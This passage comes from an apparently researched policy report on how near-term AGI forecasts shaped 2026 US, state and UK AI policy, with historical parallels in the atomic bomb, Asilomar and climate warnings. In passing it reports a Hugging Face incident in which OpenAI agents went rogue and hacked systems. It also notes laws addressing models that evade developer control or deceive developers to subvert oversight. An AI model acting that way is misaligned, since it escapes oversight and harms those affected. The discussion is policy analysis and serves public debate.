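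His other recommendation depends much more on his forecast. By the estimates he cited, OpenAI and Anthropic were each using about half of their computing power for AI research and development. He suggested cutting this to about 10%, with the rest available for customers and safety research. That cut would set a company back roughly a year if its research computing grows fivefold a year, as training computing has. The delay would be substantial to someone who expects automated research in two years, but someone who expects it in twenty would think the company was giving up a lot for little gain.

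Kokotajlo said that Amodei, Altman and Musk "haven't meaningfully paced the frontier yet". He offered a test: if the companies really slow down, their measured progress towards automated research will slow too. This test would also help to answer the charge of regulatory capture, but outsiders could run it only with data from the companies, so it depends on the transparency he asked for.

### What the midterms meant

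Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, predicts that AI will top the new Congress's agenda, with more hearings and subpoenas. It also tells companies to be careful about voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. The White House accord could therefore matter more than intended, because a committee can question a company's executives under oath about whether it kept its commitments.

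It is less clear that voters asked for any of this. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, but they talked mostly about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that pro-safety campaign groups had done well and the industry's groups had done badly.

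That record may have little to do with AI. Democrats won by wide margins that year, so a group that happened to back more of them would look successful whatever it stood for. A better measure would compare each candidate's result with the average swing in similar districts. Even if the mandate were clear, Trump could veto what the new Congress passes.

Two days after the election, Chamber of Progress, a coalition of technology companies, asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The coalition mainly hoped for consumer protection and access to the technology's benefits, rather than a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Neither house appears to have passed a bill on frontier AI by early December, which left the voluntary review and the accord as the main federal measures.

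### Burnham takes up human control

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

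This is closer to what the insiders had been saying than anything Trump adopted, and it includes their claim that automated research may be near. So far it commits Britain to very little. A parliamentary committee had called for an AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Sunak made a similar choice in 2023, when he held a summit but introduced no bill.

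### How the events fit the three streams

| Event | Stream | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, July | Problem | An event that made loss of control easier to picture |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July | Policy | A request to develop tools that did not yet exist |
| Coxon and Hubinger, 8 and 9 September | Problem | Insiders who vouched for the danger |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Problem and policy | An interpretation of the incident and a plan |
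| Kill-switch, Sanders and Casar, and Senate bills | Policy | Proposals ranging from mild to drastic |
| Statements by Johnson, Trump and Bessent | Politics | Opposition from people who controlled the decision |
| White House accord, 29 September | Policy and politics | A mild proposal with the president's support |
| Kokotajlo's testimony, 30 September | Problem and policy | A dated forecast and two recommendations |
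| Midterm elections, 3 November | Politics | New leaders in Congress but not in the White House |
| Burnham's announcement, 30 November | Politics | A head of government who backs human control |

Amodei appears in both the problem and the policy streams, much as Livingstone did in London. He interpreted an event as a warning, proposed the remedy, and ran a company that would be subject to it.

Cairney and Zahariadis suggested that attention may fade when officials know of no solution. Events in autumn 2026 don't strongly support this. Members who had no bill ready in September put the subject off until 2027 instead of dropping it, and ethanelasky found congressional staff still keen to hear from lab employees in November. But two months is a short time to judge by, and officials did have proposals to look at, even if none was close to passing. It is also unclear how much of the attention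 went to imminent AGI rather than AI in general.

The accord fits only loosely with the prediction that prepared proposals win when a window opens. Its four layers resemble the way banks have long organised their controls, with internal checks, outside auditors and a board committee, so its drafters didn't have to invent much. The ban on superintelligence, which would have needed new law and new ways of checking compliance, failed. But the administration's draft order for a self-regulatory body was also ready by August, and it stalled while the accord, a one-page pact with no legal force, went through. The order would probably have been more demanding, so the mildness of a proposal seems to have mattered more here than how long ago it was prepared.

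Opposition at the top is the best supported of the three predictions. It was on record well before September, since Trump had signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025 and cancelled a mild testing order in May. As the framework implies, Congress then passed no statute, even though the problem was recognised and many bills had been proposed. But Congress had so few sitting days that most bills would have failed anyway, even under a sympathetic Speaker.

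There will be better tests over the next year. If the new House and Senate pass no serious AI bill, Johnson's opposition was not the only obstacle in Congress. If they pass one over Trump's veto, that would count against the prediction about hostile politics. In Britain, Burnham has said he is in favour, so if he still has no bill after the G20 summit, something other than hostility must be holding it back.

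### Why the attention came in September

Coxon's post came just before the surge in Congress, but the timing doesn't prove that the post was the main cause. At least three other things could have been.

There is good reason to think the Hugging Face incident shaped what people proposed. Amodei and Kokotajlo both relied on it, Lieu argued for his bill by talking about agents that "go rogue", and the accord has a clause on hacking. The incident is a weaker explanation for the rush in Congress, which began seven weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. The summer recess may explain part of the gap, since Congress returned only on 14 September. Members can post during a recess, so counting their statements about AI for each week since July would help. A steady rise through August would suggest that the incident caused the rush, while a jump on 9 September would suggest that Coxon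 did.

Anger over data centres was older and broader. It probably made voters and politicians more willing to believe the worst about AI companies, and the only AI-related bill Johnson planned to bring to the floor that month was about data centres. But anger about electricity bills doesn't explain why members asked for kill switches. If it was the main cause, members whose districts had contested data centre projects should have responded to Coxon more often than otherwise similar members. Letters from constituents would show whether people were writing about extinction or their electricity bills.

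The approaching election gave Democrats a reason to attack Johnson for doing nothing, and gave members of both parties a reason to appear concerned. Only about a third of senators were up for election, so they can be compared with colleagues in the same party who had years left in their terms. If the senators facing voters spoke up much more, the campaign was driving the attention. Another test is whether members keep speaking up after the election, since talk meant only for the campaign should fade by spring.

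Burnham's announcement is some evidence that neither the midterms nor American data centres were necessary, because no British general election was near. We can't use it to distinguish the effect of the incident from that of the insiders, since Britain heard about both. Burnham may also have wanted, as Sunak did, to give Britain a leading part in something important.

Most likely, the incident gave the warnings their substance, Coxon and Hubinger influenced when Congress noticed, and the election determined which party made use of it. Coxon and Hubinger's role is the easiest of these to overstate. In July, senior staff at every major lab had asked for a way to slow AI, so Congress might well have reached the same point that autumn after another resignation or the next rogue agent.

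## Which framings of the claim become policy

In September 2026 Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to ban superintelligence, while Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushing to regulate AI would lose the race to China. Someone who expects AGI within three years could take either side, because a forecast gives only a date. Officials also need a view of what might go wrong, who would be responsible and what would help, and they get it from how the claim is framed.

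One person can draw opposed policies from the same forecast. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block the release of dangerous AI models. He also wanted regulators to approve new drugs faster, because approval takes seven to eight years and AI may soon produce more candidates than they can handle.

| Framing | Cause it names | Remedy it implies | Main advocates | Furthest it has got in law |
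|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and extinction | Companies racing to build systems they can't control | Pacing, a pause or a ban | ControlAI, Kokotajlo, Coxon | State duties to disclose and report; an EU duty to reduce systemic risks |
| Race with China | A rival state getting AGI first | Building faster, guarding secrets, withholding chips | Aschenbrenner, Sacks | Export controls on chips |
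| Cyberattack and bioweapons | People misusing capable models | Testing before release, better security | Amodei; Bessent on cyberattack | The same state duties; voluntary federal testing |
| Job loss | Employers replacing staff with AI | Wage insurance, retraining, income support | Amodei, trade unions | Mostly data collection, such as a question about automation on New York's layoff notices |
| AGI talk as a distraction from present harms | Companies selling harmful products now | Rules on privacy, deepfakes and discrimination | AI Now Institute | Many binding state laws |

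The measures that have advanced furthest depend least on AGI being near. Rules on deepfakes don't depend on it at all. The Commerce Department imposed its main chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and justified them largely by citing military uses.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission put an AGI programme at the top of its 32 recommendations to Congress in November 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024). The commission wanted leading AI companies to get long-term contracts and funding, and the Pentagon to give the project national priority. It didn't say how the money should be invested.

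Its definition of AGI set two different standards. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the definition covered systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains". These systems would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. A programme could reach the first standard years before the second, so Congress would have had to decide which one it was funding.

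Critics thought the commission had little evidence that China was running such a programme. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. That connection is a reason to look for the evidence behind the recommendation, though it doesn't make the recommendation wrong.

The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* overstated the authority of the proposal, which came from a commission that only advises Congress. Congress appears never to have created the programme. The nearest thing is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. It aims to apply AI to scientific research, not to build AGI.

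The race framing has still had a large effect on policy. Companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, so people who wanted speed mostly needed the government not to intervene, which requires no new law. Sacks warned about China when he persuaded Trump to cancel the May 2026 signing, and Johnson gave the same warning when he declined to hurry.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ computing operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers of these models would have needed a safety plan before training began, a way to shut the model down, and safeguards that outsiders could audit, according to the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed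 an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the case for the bill and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also thought it ignored how people would use a model and was not based on evidence about where AI was heading. He said he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the preceding 30 days.

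Newsom then appointed a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Senator Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to carry out their recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 keeps the 2024 bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a revenue threshold for its strictest duties, so Newsom's complaint about covering only the largest developers applies even more to SB 53. But it drops the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the new state board. This suggests that how demanding the duties were mattered more to him than the complaint he stressed in 2024. However, the experts' report had also given him some of the evidence he asked for, and a state department must now review the thresholds every year.

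The bill lost more on its way through the legislature. According to the same committee's *SB 53* (2025), lawmakers made these changes to satisfy opponents:

- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
- They let companies keep their assessments of risks from internal use out of public view.

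The committee called the result "very light-touch". Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find out who is breaking the rules.

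### New York and Illinois

New York similarly narrowed its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after lawmakers agreed to drop the ban and bring the text close to California's. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's.

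Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, adding a requirement that the largest developers pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors will check whether a company follows its own standards. A company with undemanding standards can therefore pass easily. The law firm Akerman compares the approach to securities law, in which the state makes companies disclose risks and leaves the public to judge them.

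| Duty on the largest developers | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Get an outside audit | Yes | No | No | From 2028 |
| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Not release a model that is unreasonably risky | Yes | No | No | No |

California's lawmakers gave up an audit requirement in September 2025, but Illinois passed it the following May, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits* (2026). Any of three things might explain the difference. Claude Mythos Preview had appeared in between, Illinois could copy most of its text from two other states, and Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill.

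### Amodei's move to mandatory testing

Anthropic supported all three laws, though Amodei says they weren't enough. In June 2026 he said he had asked for so little because most policymakers were still unconvinced in 2023 and 2024, and transparency rules "felt like all that was possible".

Amodei also doubted that anyone could write good safety rules so early. Nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear or how to test for them, so a law might create pointless work and miss the real problem. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei wrote that under a fixed list of rules, those that matter very little can end up taking 95% of the effort. Transparency would meanwhile produce evidence for better-targeted laws.

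By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, and he proposed rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. An independent evaluator would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers, ranging from cyberattack to automated research. If a model posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, the government could block or deter its release. The evaluator could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism.

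Much of this resembles SB 1047, which Anthropic had asked Wiener to soften. Amodei explains the change by saying that testing had become practical and the danger concrete. A less generous explanation is that by 2026 Anthropic could easily afford to comply, though a power to block releases would threaten its income as much as any other lab's.

The comparison with aviation fits some of the dangers better than others. Engineers understand why wings fail, and evaluators can count the software flaws a model finds. But there is no agreed test for whether people could lose control of a model, so a regulator would have to set a pass mark for something researchers don't yet know how to measure.

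Amodei wrote in June that stricter measures might be needed one day, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". Three months later he was calling for pacing. Neither Congress nor any US state appears to have enacted even the June proposal by early December.

### What gets a legislator's attention

Insiders tend to bring policymakers stories, such as a resignation or an escaped AI agent, while governments often say they want expertise. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe an experiment that compared the two. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received one of six versions at random. The email contained a story, expert information or only background about the think tank, and it presented AI as a matter of either international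 competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition. The researchers then recorded who clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar.

The published paper *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised legislative offices' engagement by 28% compared with a background email, and that stories raised it by 34%. That gap is too small to show that stories work better. Framing the issue around ethics did as well as framing it around competition. Offices engaged more in states with little experience of AI policy and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

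This suggests that an insider with a good story can get legislators' attention, especially in a state that is new to the subject. But clicking a link takes far less commitment than voting for a bill, and the stories the researchers describe were about China and facial recognition rather than AGI.

A second study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), looked at whether Congress follows the public. It used 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the tag #AI and 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. In a week when public posting rose by one standard deviation, a fairly typical swing, members posted about 1.5 more messages about AI than their usual 6.7, an increase of 22%.

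| What the public posted about | Rise in Congress's posts on the same theme | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition between states | 4% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real link, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Schiff concluded that the public led Congress on innovation but had no special influence on ethics. The ethics result is less clear, because 13% isn't reliably different from 20%, and a real effect is easy to miss when members post about ethics only twice a week. An outside event could also have prompted both groups to post. Over the three years, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI posts to about half, so members were becoming more interested in it for some reason.

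Schiff's data end three years before ChatGPT, and people who tag their posts #AI are an unusual sample of the public. The study therefore gives little reason to expect that Congress will adopt a popular framing of AGI.

### What moves voters

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the most direct test of how a short timeline affects public opinion, a survey of 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They told some respondents that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, others by 2030 and others by 2060, and gave a control group no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about losing jobs or support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income. Taken together, the three groups given a date worried more than the control group but didn't want different policies.

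The only date that significantly raised worry by itself was 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that people may have found it more believable. Zhang's three earlier experiments, reported in Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), similarly found that warnings about automation did not increase support for preparing workers for it. Voters might react differently to a short timeline when the proposed remedy is a safety law, but these experiments didn't test that.

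Messages about extinction also do badly when people compare them with messages on other subjects. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs came first and messages about children also did well, while existential risk came last of six themes. The researchers wanted to find out how to mobilise the public, but they measured what people said, not whether anyone signed a petition. The method also only ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't show whether the lowest-ranked theme has any effect. It probably has some, since headlines about catastrophe raised concern in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi.

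A real incident may persuade people more than an executive's warning. In late July 2026 the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing, on a script that cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants hadn't heard of, and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". This evidence is only suggestive, because the firm published no sample sizes and changed other parts of the script at the same time. It does fit events in Washington that spring, when officials who had been unmoved by forecasts responded to Mythos.

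Participants in July already supported specific measures, such as incident reporting and a kill switch, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Larger polls had similar results. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch is easy to favour when the question mentions no drawback, but Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of 1,330 adults, including majorities of Republicans and Democrats, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

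Few voters seem to have cared enough about AI to make politicians act. The newsletter *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cited polling in which AI was not yet among Americans' top 20 issues.

### Why disclosure passed and bans did not

Legislators can vote for disclosure, as they can for Carson's proposals, without having a view on AGI. To vote for a ban on superintelligence, they have to believe that it is possible and dangerous, and that other countries won't build it first.

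Disclosure was also a small burden, and not only for Anthropic. The opening of SB 53, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), notes that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Business groups still opposed the bill. The committee still listed Chamber of Progress among the opponents in September 2025, though the coalition may not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. Fourteen months later, it asked Congress for AI safety standards.

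These laws give some support to the prediction that proposals prepared in advance get adopted. SB 53 reused parts of SB 1047, and New York and Illinois reused SB 53. But the ban on risky releases was just as well prepared, with definitions and penalties already drafted in SB 1047 and in New York's first version, and it was dropped both times. Preparation helped get a bill onto the decision agenda, but which provisions survived seems to have depended on how mild they were, as with the White House accord.

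Mild laws can become stricter, as Illinois shows. If disclosure reveals a serious problem, people who want a power to block releases will have better evidence than they had in 2024. But a transparency law could also make stricter laws less likely, because the politicians who passed it can say they have dealt with AI.

### Whether any law requires alignment

Testing can reveal that a model is misaligned, meaning it pursues something other than what people want, and disclosure can inform the public, but neither makes the model aligned.

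SB 53 deals with misalignment in three places. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to $1 billion in damage. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical in all three states.

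The law requires companies to plan for misalignment, follow the plan and report failures. A company could truthfully say it doesn't know how to align superintelligence, as Hubinger said of Anthropic, and keep building it without breaking the law.

Even the reporting duty has gaps. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on deception might have applied. That clause excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive the company, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies.

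The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The act's recitals help courts interpret it but impose no duties, and one of them mentions problems of control relating to "alignment with human intent". A developer that ignored such a problem could therefore be breaking European law, but the act requires it to manage the risk, not to show that its model is aligned.

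Lawmakers have a good reason not to require companies to prove that their most advanced models are aligned. Nobody has a clear idea of how to write alignment into a technical standard, just as nobody did for AI ethics in 2019, so for now such a requirement would amount to a ban.

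## Earlier warnings from scientists: fission, recombinant DNA and climate

Scientists have warned governments about new dangers before, and the outcomes of some of those warnings are now known. Physicists told President Roosevelt in 1939 that atomic bombs might be possible. In 1974 biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain genetic experiments, and in 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun. All three warnings won official attention. The United States took about two and a half years to start a full bomb programme and two years to issue rules on genetic research, but 34 years to pass a major climate law.

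### Einstein's letter

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. He knew of no element that would sustain one until German chemists split uranium in December 1938. Szilard urged other physicists to keep their results secret, but a French team published the crucial measurements in April 1939.

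The first approach to the US government achieved little. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official 1945 account, the physicist Enrico Fermi met Navy representatives in March 1939, and they asked to be kept informed. Szilard then drafted a letter to Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign.

In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, Einstein (1939) was careful to say how sure he was of each claim. He thought it "almost certain" that physicists would soon achieve a chain reaction in uranium. He called powerful bombs "conceivable -- though much less certain", and warned that they might be too heavy for aircraft. His evidence about Germany was thin. It had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and a senior official's son worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. Einstein asked for a trusted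 go-between to keep officials informed, look for uranium ore and raise money, partly from private donors, but he didn't ask for a bomb project.

Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, took the message to the president. "No scientist could sell it to him," he said later, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017). Sachs insisted on speaking to Roosevelt in person because he thought public figures saw too much print to take it in. The outbreak of war delayed the meeting until 11 October. Sachs gave his own summary, which covered nuclear power and medicine before bombs. Einstein had cautiously used the word "conceivable", but by Sachs's account Roosevelt took the message as a simple threat, replying that what Sachs wanted was "to see the Nazis don't blow us up".

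Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010), reports that the committee's work led to a first grant of $6,000 in February 1940. Even Fermi had seen "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. A review in May 1941 estimated that a bomb could not be built before 1945, and a second review that July did not promise any immediate applications.

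### The MAUD report

The American reviewers had been thinking about slow neutrons, which split uranium-235 easily but would let a bomb blow itself apart before much of it had reacted. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, worked out what fast neutrons would do in nearly pure uranium-235 and estimated that a pound or two would be enough, whereas an earlier published estimate had put the amount needed at 13 tons or more.

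Britain set up the MAUD Committee to check whether an atomic bomb could be built. The committee wrote that it had started with "more skepticism than belief", but its final report in July 1941 concluded that a bomb was practicable (MAUD Committee, 1941). The report estimated that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It also estimated that a plant making enough for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million and could supply the first bomb's uranium by the end of 1943.

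Several of these figures were badly wrong. Ord (2022) calculates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the American plants cost more than 40 times the British estimate. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 13,000 tons of TNT, but it used five or six times as much uranium as the committee had expected and was ready a year and a half later than hoped. But the report explained how the bomb would work and how to make the material for it, so other scientists could check its claims.

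Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States in August 1941 to find out why nobody had responded to the British findings, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. He learned that Briggs had locked them in his safe, and went to see Ernest Lawrence, a leading American physicist, who helped him press the case in Washington. Oliphant was not the only source for Vannevar Bush, who by then ran the government's wartime research. Gosling writes that Bush had received a draft of the findings in July through an American office in London.

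Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October and asked an American committee to check them. The committee was less optimistic but agreed on the main point. Roosevelt gave his approval on 19 January 1942, six months after the British report. Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor in the meantime, which made any weapons programme easier to approve, but Bush had won Roosevelt's support for faster research two months before the attack. Ord reports that the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three.

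Historians disagree about how much Einstein's letter mattered. The museum calls it vital, and Gosling treats Roosevelt's response as the first of many decisions that led to the bomb. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that the outcome would have been very different without it, because the first committee mainly produced reports and the push came from Britain. He adds that the government encouraged the legend by slipping copies of the letter into the Smyth Report, since few people could argue with a famous pacifist who had thought the bomb necessary. Katja Grace reached a similar conclusion in a study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. MIRI's *New report* (2015) says the committee doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration.

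The evidence favours Wellerstein. Two years after the letter, American reviewers still couldn't promise a useful weapon, and they changed their minds within months of seeing a technical case.

### A race with one runner

The physicists were right that an atomic bomb could be built, but they overestimated the threat from Germany, which was little nearer to a weapon in 1945 than when the war began. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he would have done nothing.

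*Are you really in a race?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this to AI. It argues that fear of a German bomb may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and that fear of a Chinese lead could similarly push the United States into a needless sprint to AGI. The post overstates the letter by describing it as advocating a Manhattan Project. The MAUD report fits the argument better. The committee behind it knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to get heavy water, a material used in nuclear research, and thought any capable physicist might hit on the same approach. That evidence made it reasonable to fear a German bomb, even though the fear proved mistaken.

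The post's best advice is to find out whether a rival is really racing. Critics raised the same question about the US-China commission's AGI proposal. But Ord, who also wants AI researchers to learn from the bomb, warns that the two cases differ in important ways. The world is not in a total war, AI is not only a weapon, and companies are doing much of the work. Another difference is that nobody can yet calculate how much computing power AGI needs, whereas Frisch and Peierls could use a few measurements to calculate roughly how much uranium a bomb needed.

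### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course at another laboratory, heard about the plan and worried that the experiment might give people cancer. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that Pollack and a colleague drafted a warning to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it. Berg put off the experiment.

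More biologists became worried as the technique got easier, and in 1973 the participants at a scientific conference decided to make their concerns public. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published the Berg letter. It asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. One would give bacteria a resistance gene that their species didn't already have. The other would attach genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass on.

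The signatories wrote that the biological properties of the new DNA "cannot be completely predicted in advance" (quoted in *Trust in Science*), but they didn't claim to know that the experiments were dangerous. They were also less expert than they might have seemed. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, biochemists did much of the early work and had less experience than microbiologists in handling biological hazards.

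But the signatories had the unusual advantage of asking for restraint from a small group that included themselves. They needed no new law, and because stopping put their own research at risk, the request was hard to dismiss as self-serving. Berg later wrote that laboratories everywhere had respected the moratorium.

### From Asilomar to the failed bills

About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. A few lawyers also attended and warned that scientists could be sued if an experiment hurt someone. The meeting ended with a plan to let most work resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. These included four levels of physical containment and the use of weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

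In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology, turned this plan into detailed guidelines. Grant holders who ignored them could lose their funding. The guidelines didn't bind companies or other privately funded researchers, which gave Congress a reason to act.

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA research in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission with power over all such research, while a House bill would mostly have extended the NIH rules to everyone. Many biologists who had supported the moratorium now lobbied against regulation. They had new evidence, as experts who met that June thought the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ, whatever genes scientists added. Kennedy dropped his bill in September, and Congress passed none of the others.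 The NIH loosened its guidelines in 1978 and several times in the early 1980s.

Local government went further than Congress. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend the riskier recombinant DNA experiments while a panel of residents studied them. The panel recommended letting the work continue with some extra precautions, which the council made law in February 1977. The panel showed that people with no training in molecular biology could reach a sensible decision about the research in a few months.

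The epidemics that biologists had feared from recombinant DNA experiments never came. That doesn't make their warning wrong, because they had said only that the risk was unknown, and research then showed it was low. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, came to regret it as an overreaction. But finding out the risk was worth delaying a few kinds of experiment for less than a year.

### What Asilomar left out

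Critics object that Asilomar dealt with little besides laboratory safety. *A Controversy On Tape* lists three questions that the new technique had raised: whether altered organisms could endanger public health, whether moving genes between species was ethical, and whether the technique would lead to the genetic engineering of people. Asilomar took up only the first. Yet the public had been arguing about the engineering of people for years, and *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes a medical journal that tried to calm those fears in 1973. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda.

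The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that treating the issue as a technical one helped scientists keep control of it. Questions about containment were for biologists to answer, and once they decided the hazard was small, there seemed to be no reason left for regulation. Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed the moratorium and scientists alone had lifted it. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared them to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade.

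The organisers' best defence is that they could settle containment in four days, and would probably have settled nothing if they had tried to discuss everything. Weapons were also a matter for governments, and the treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Neither point explains why the choice of topic should have been left to scientists. The treaty also proved a weak substitute, since the Soviet Union joined it and still secretly built a huge biological weapons programme.

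In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to Asilomar, the conference centre where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The researchers drew up 23 principles for developing AI safely, but these are harder to enforce than the rules that followed the 1975 meeting. The NIH could withhold grants from biologists who broke its rules, whereas the largest AI companies pay for their own research.

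### Hansen's testimony

Scientists had understood the greenhouse effect for decades, and in 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel had estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Hansen, who ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, made a similar case to senators in November 1987, but it drew little notice.

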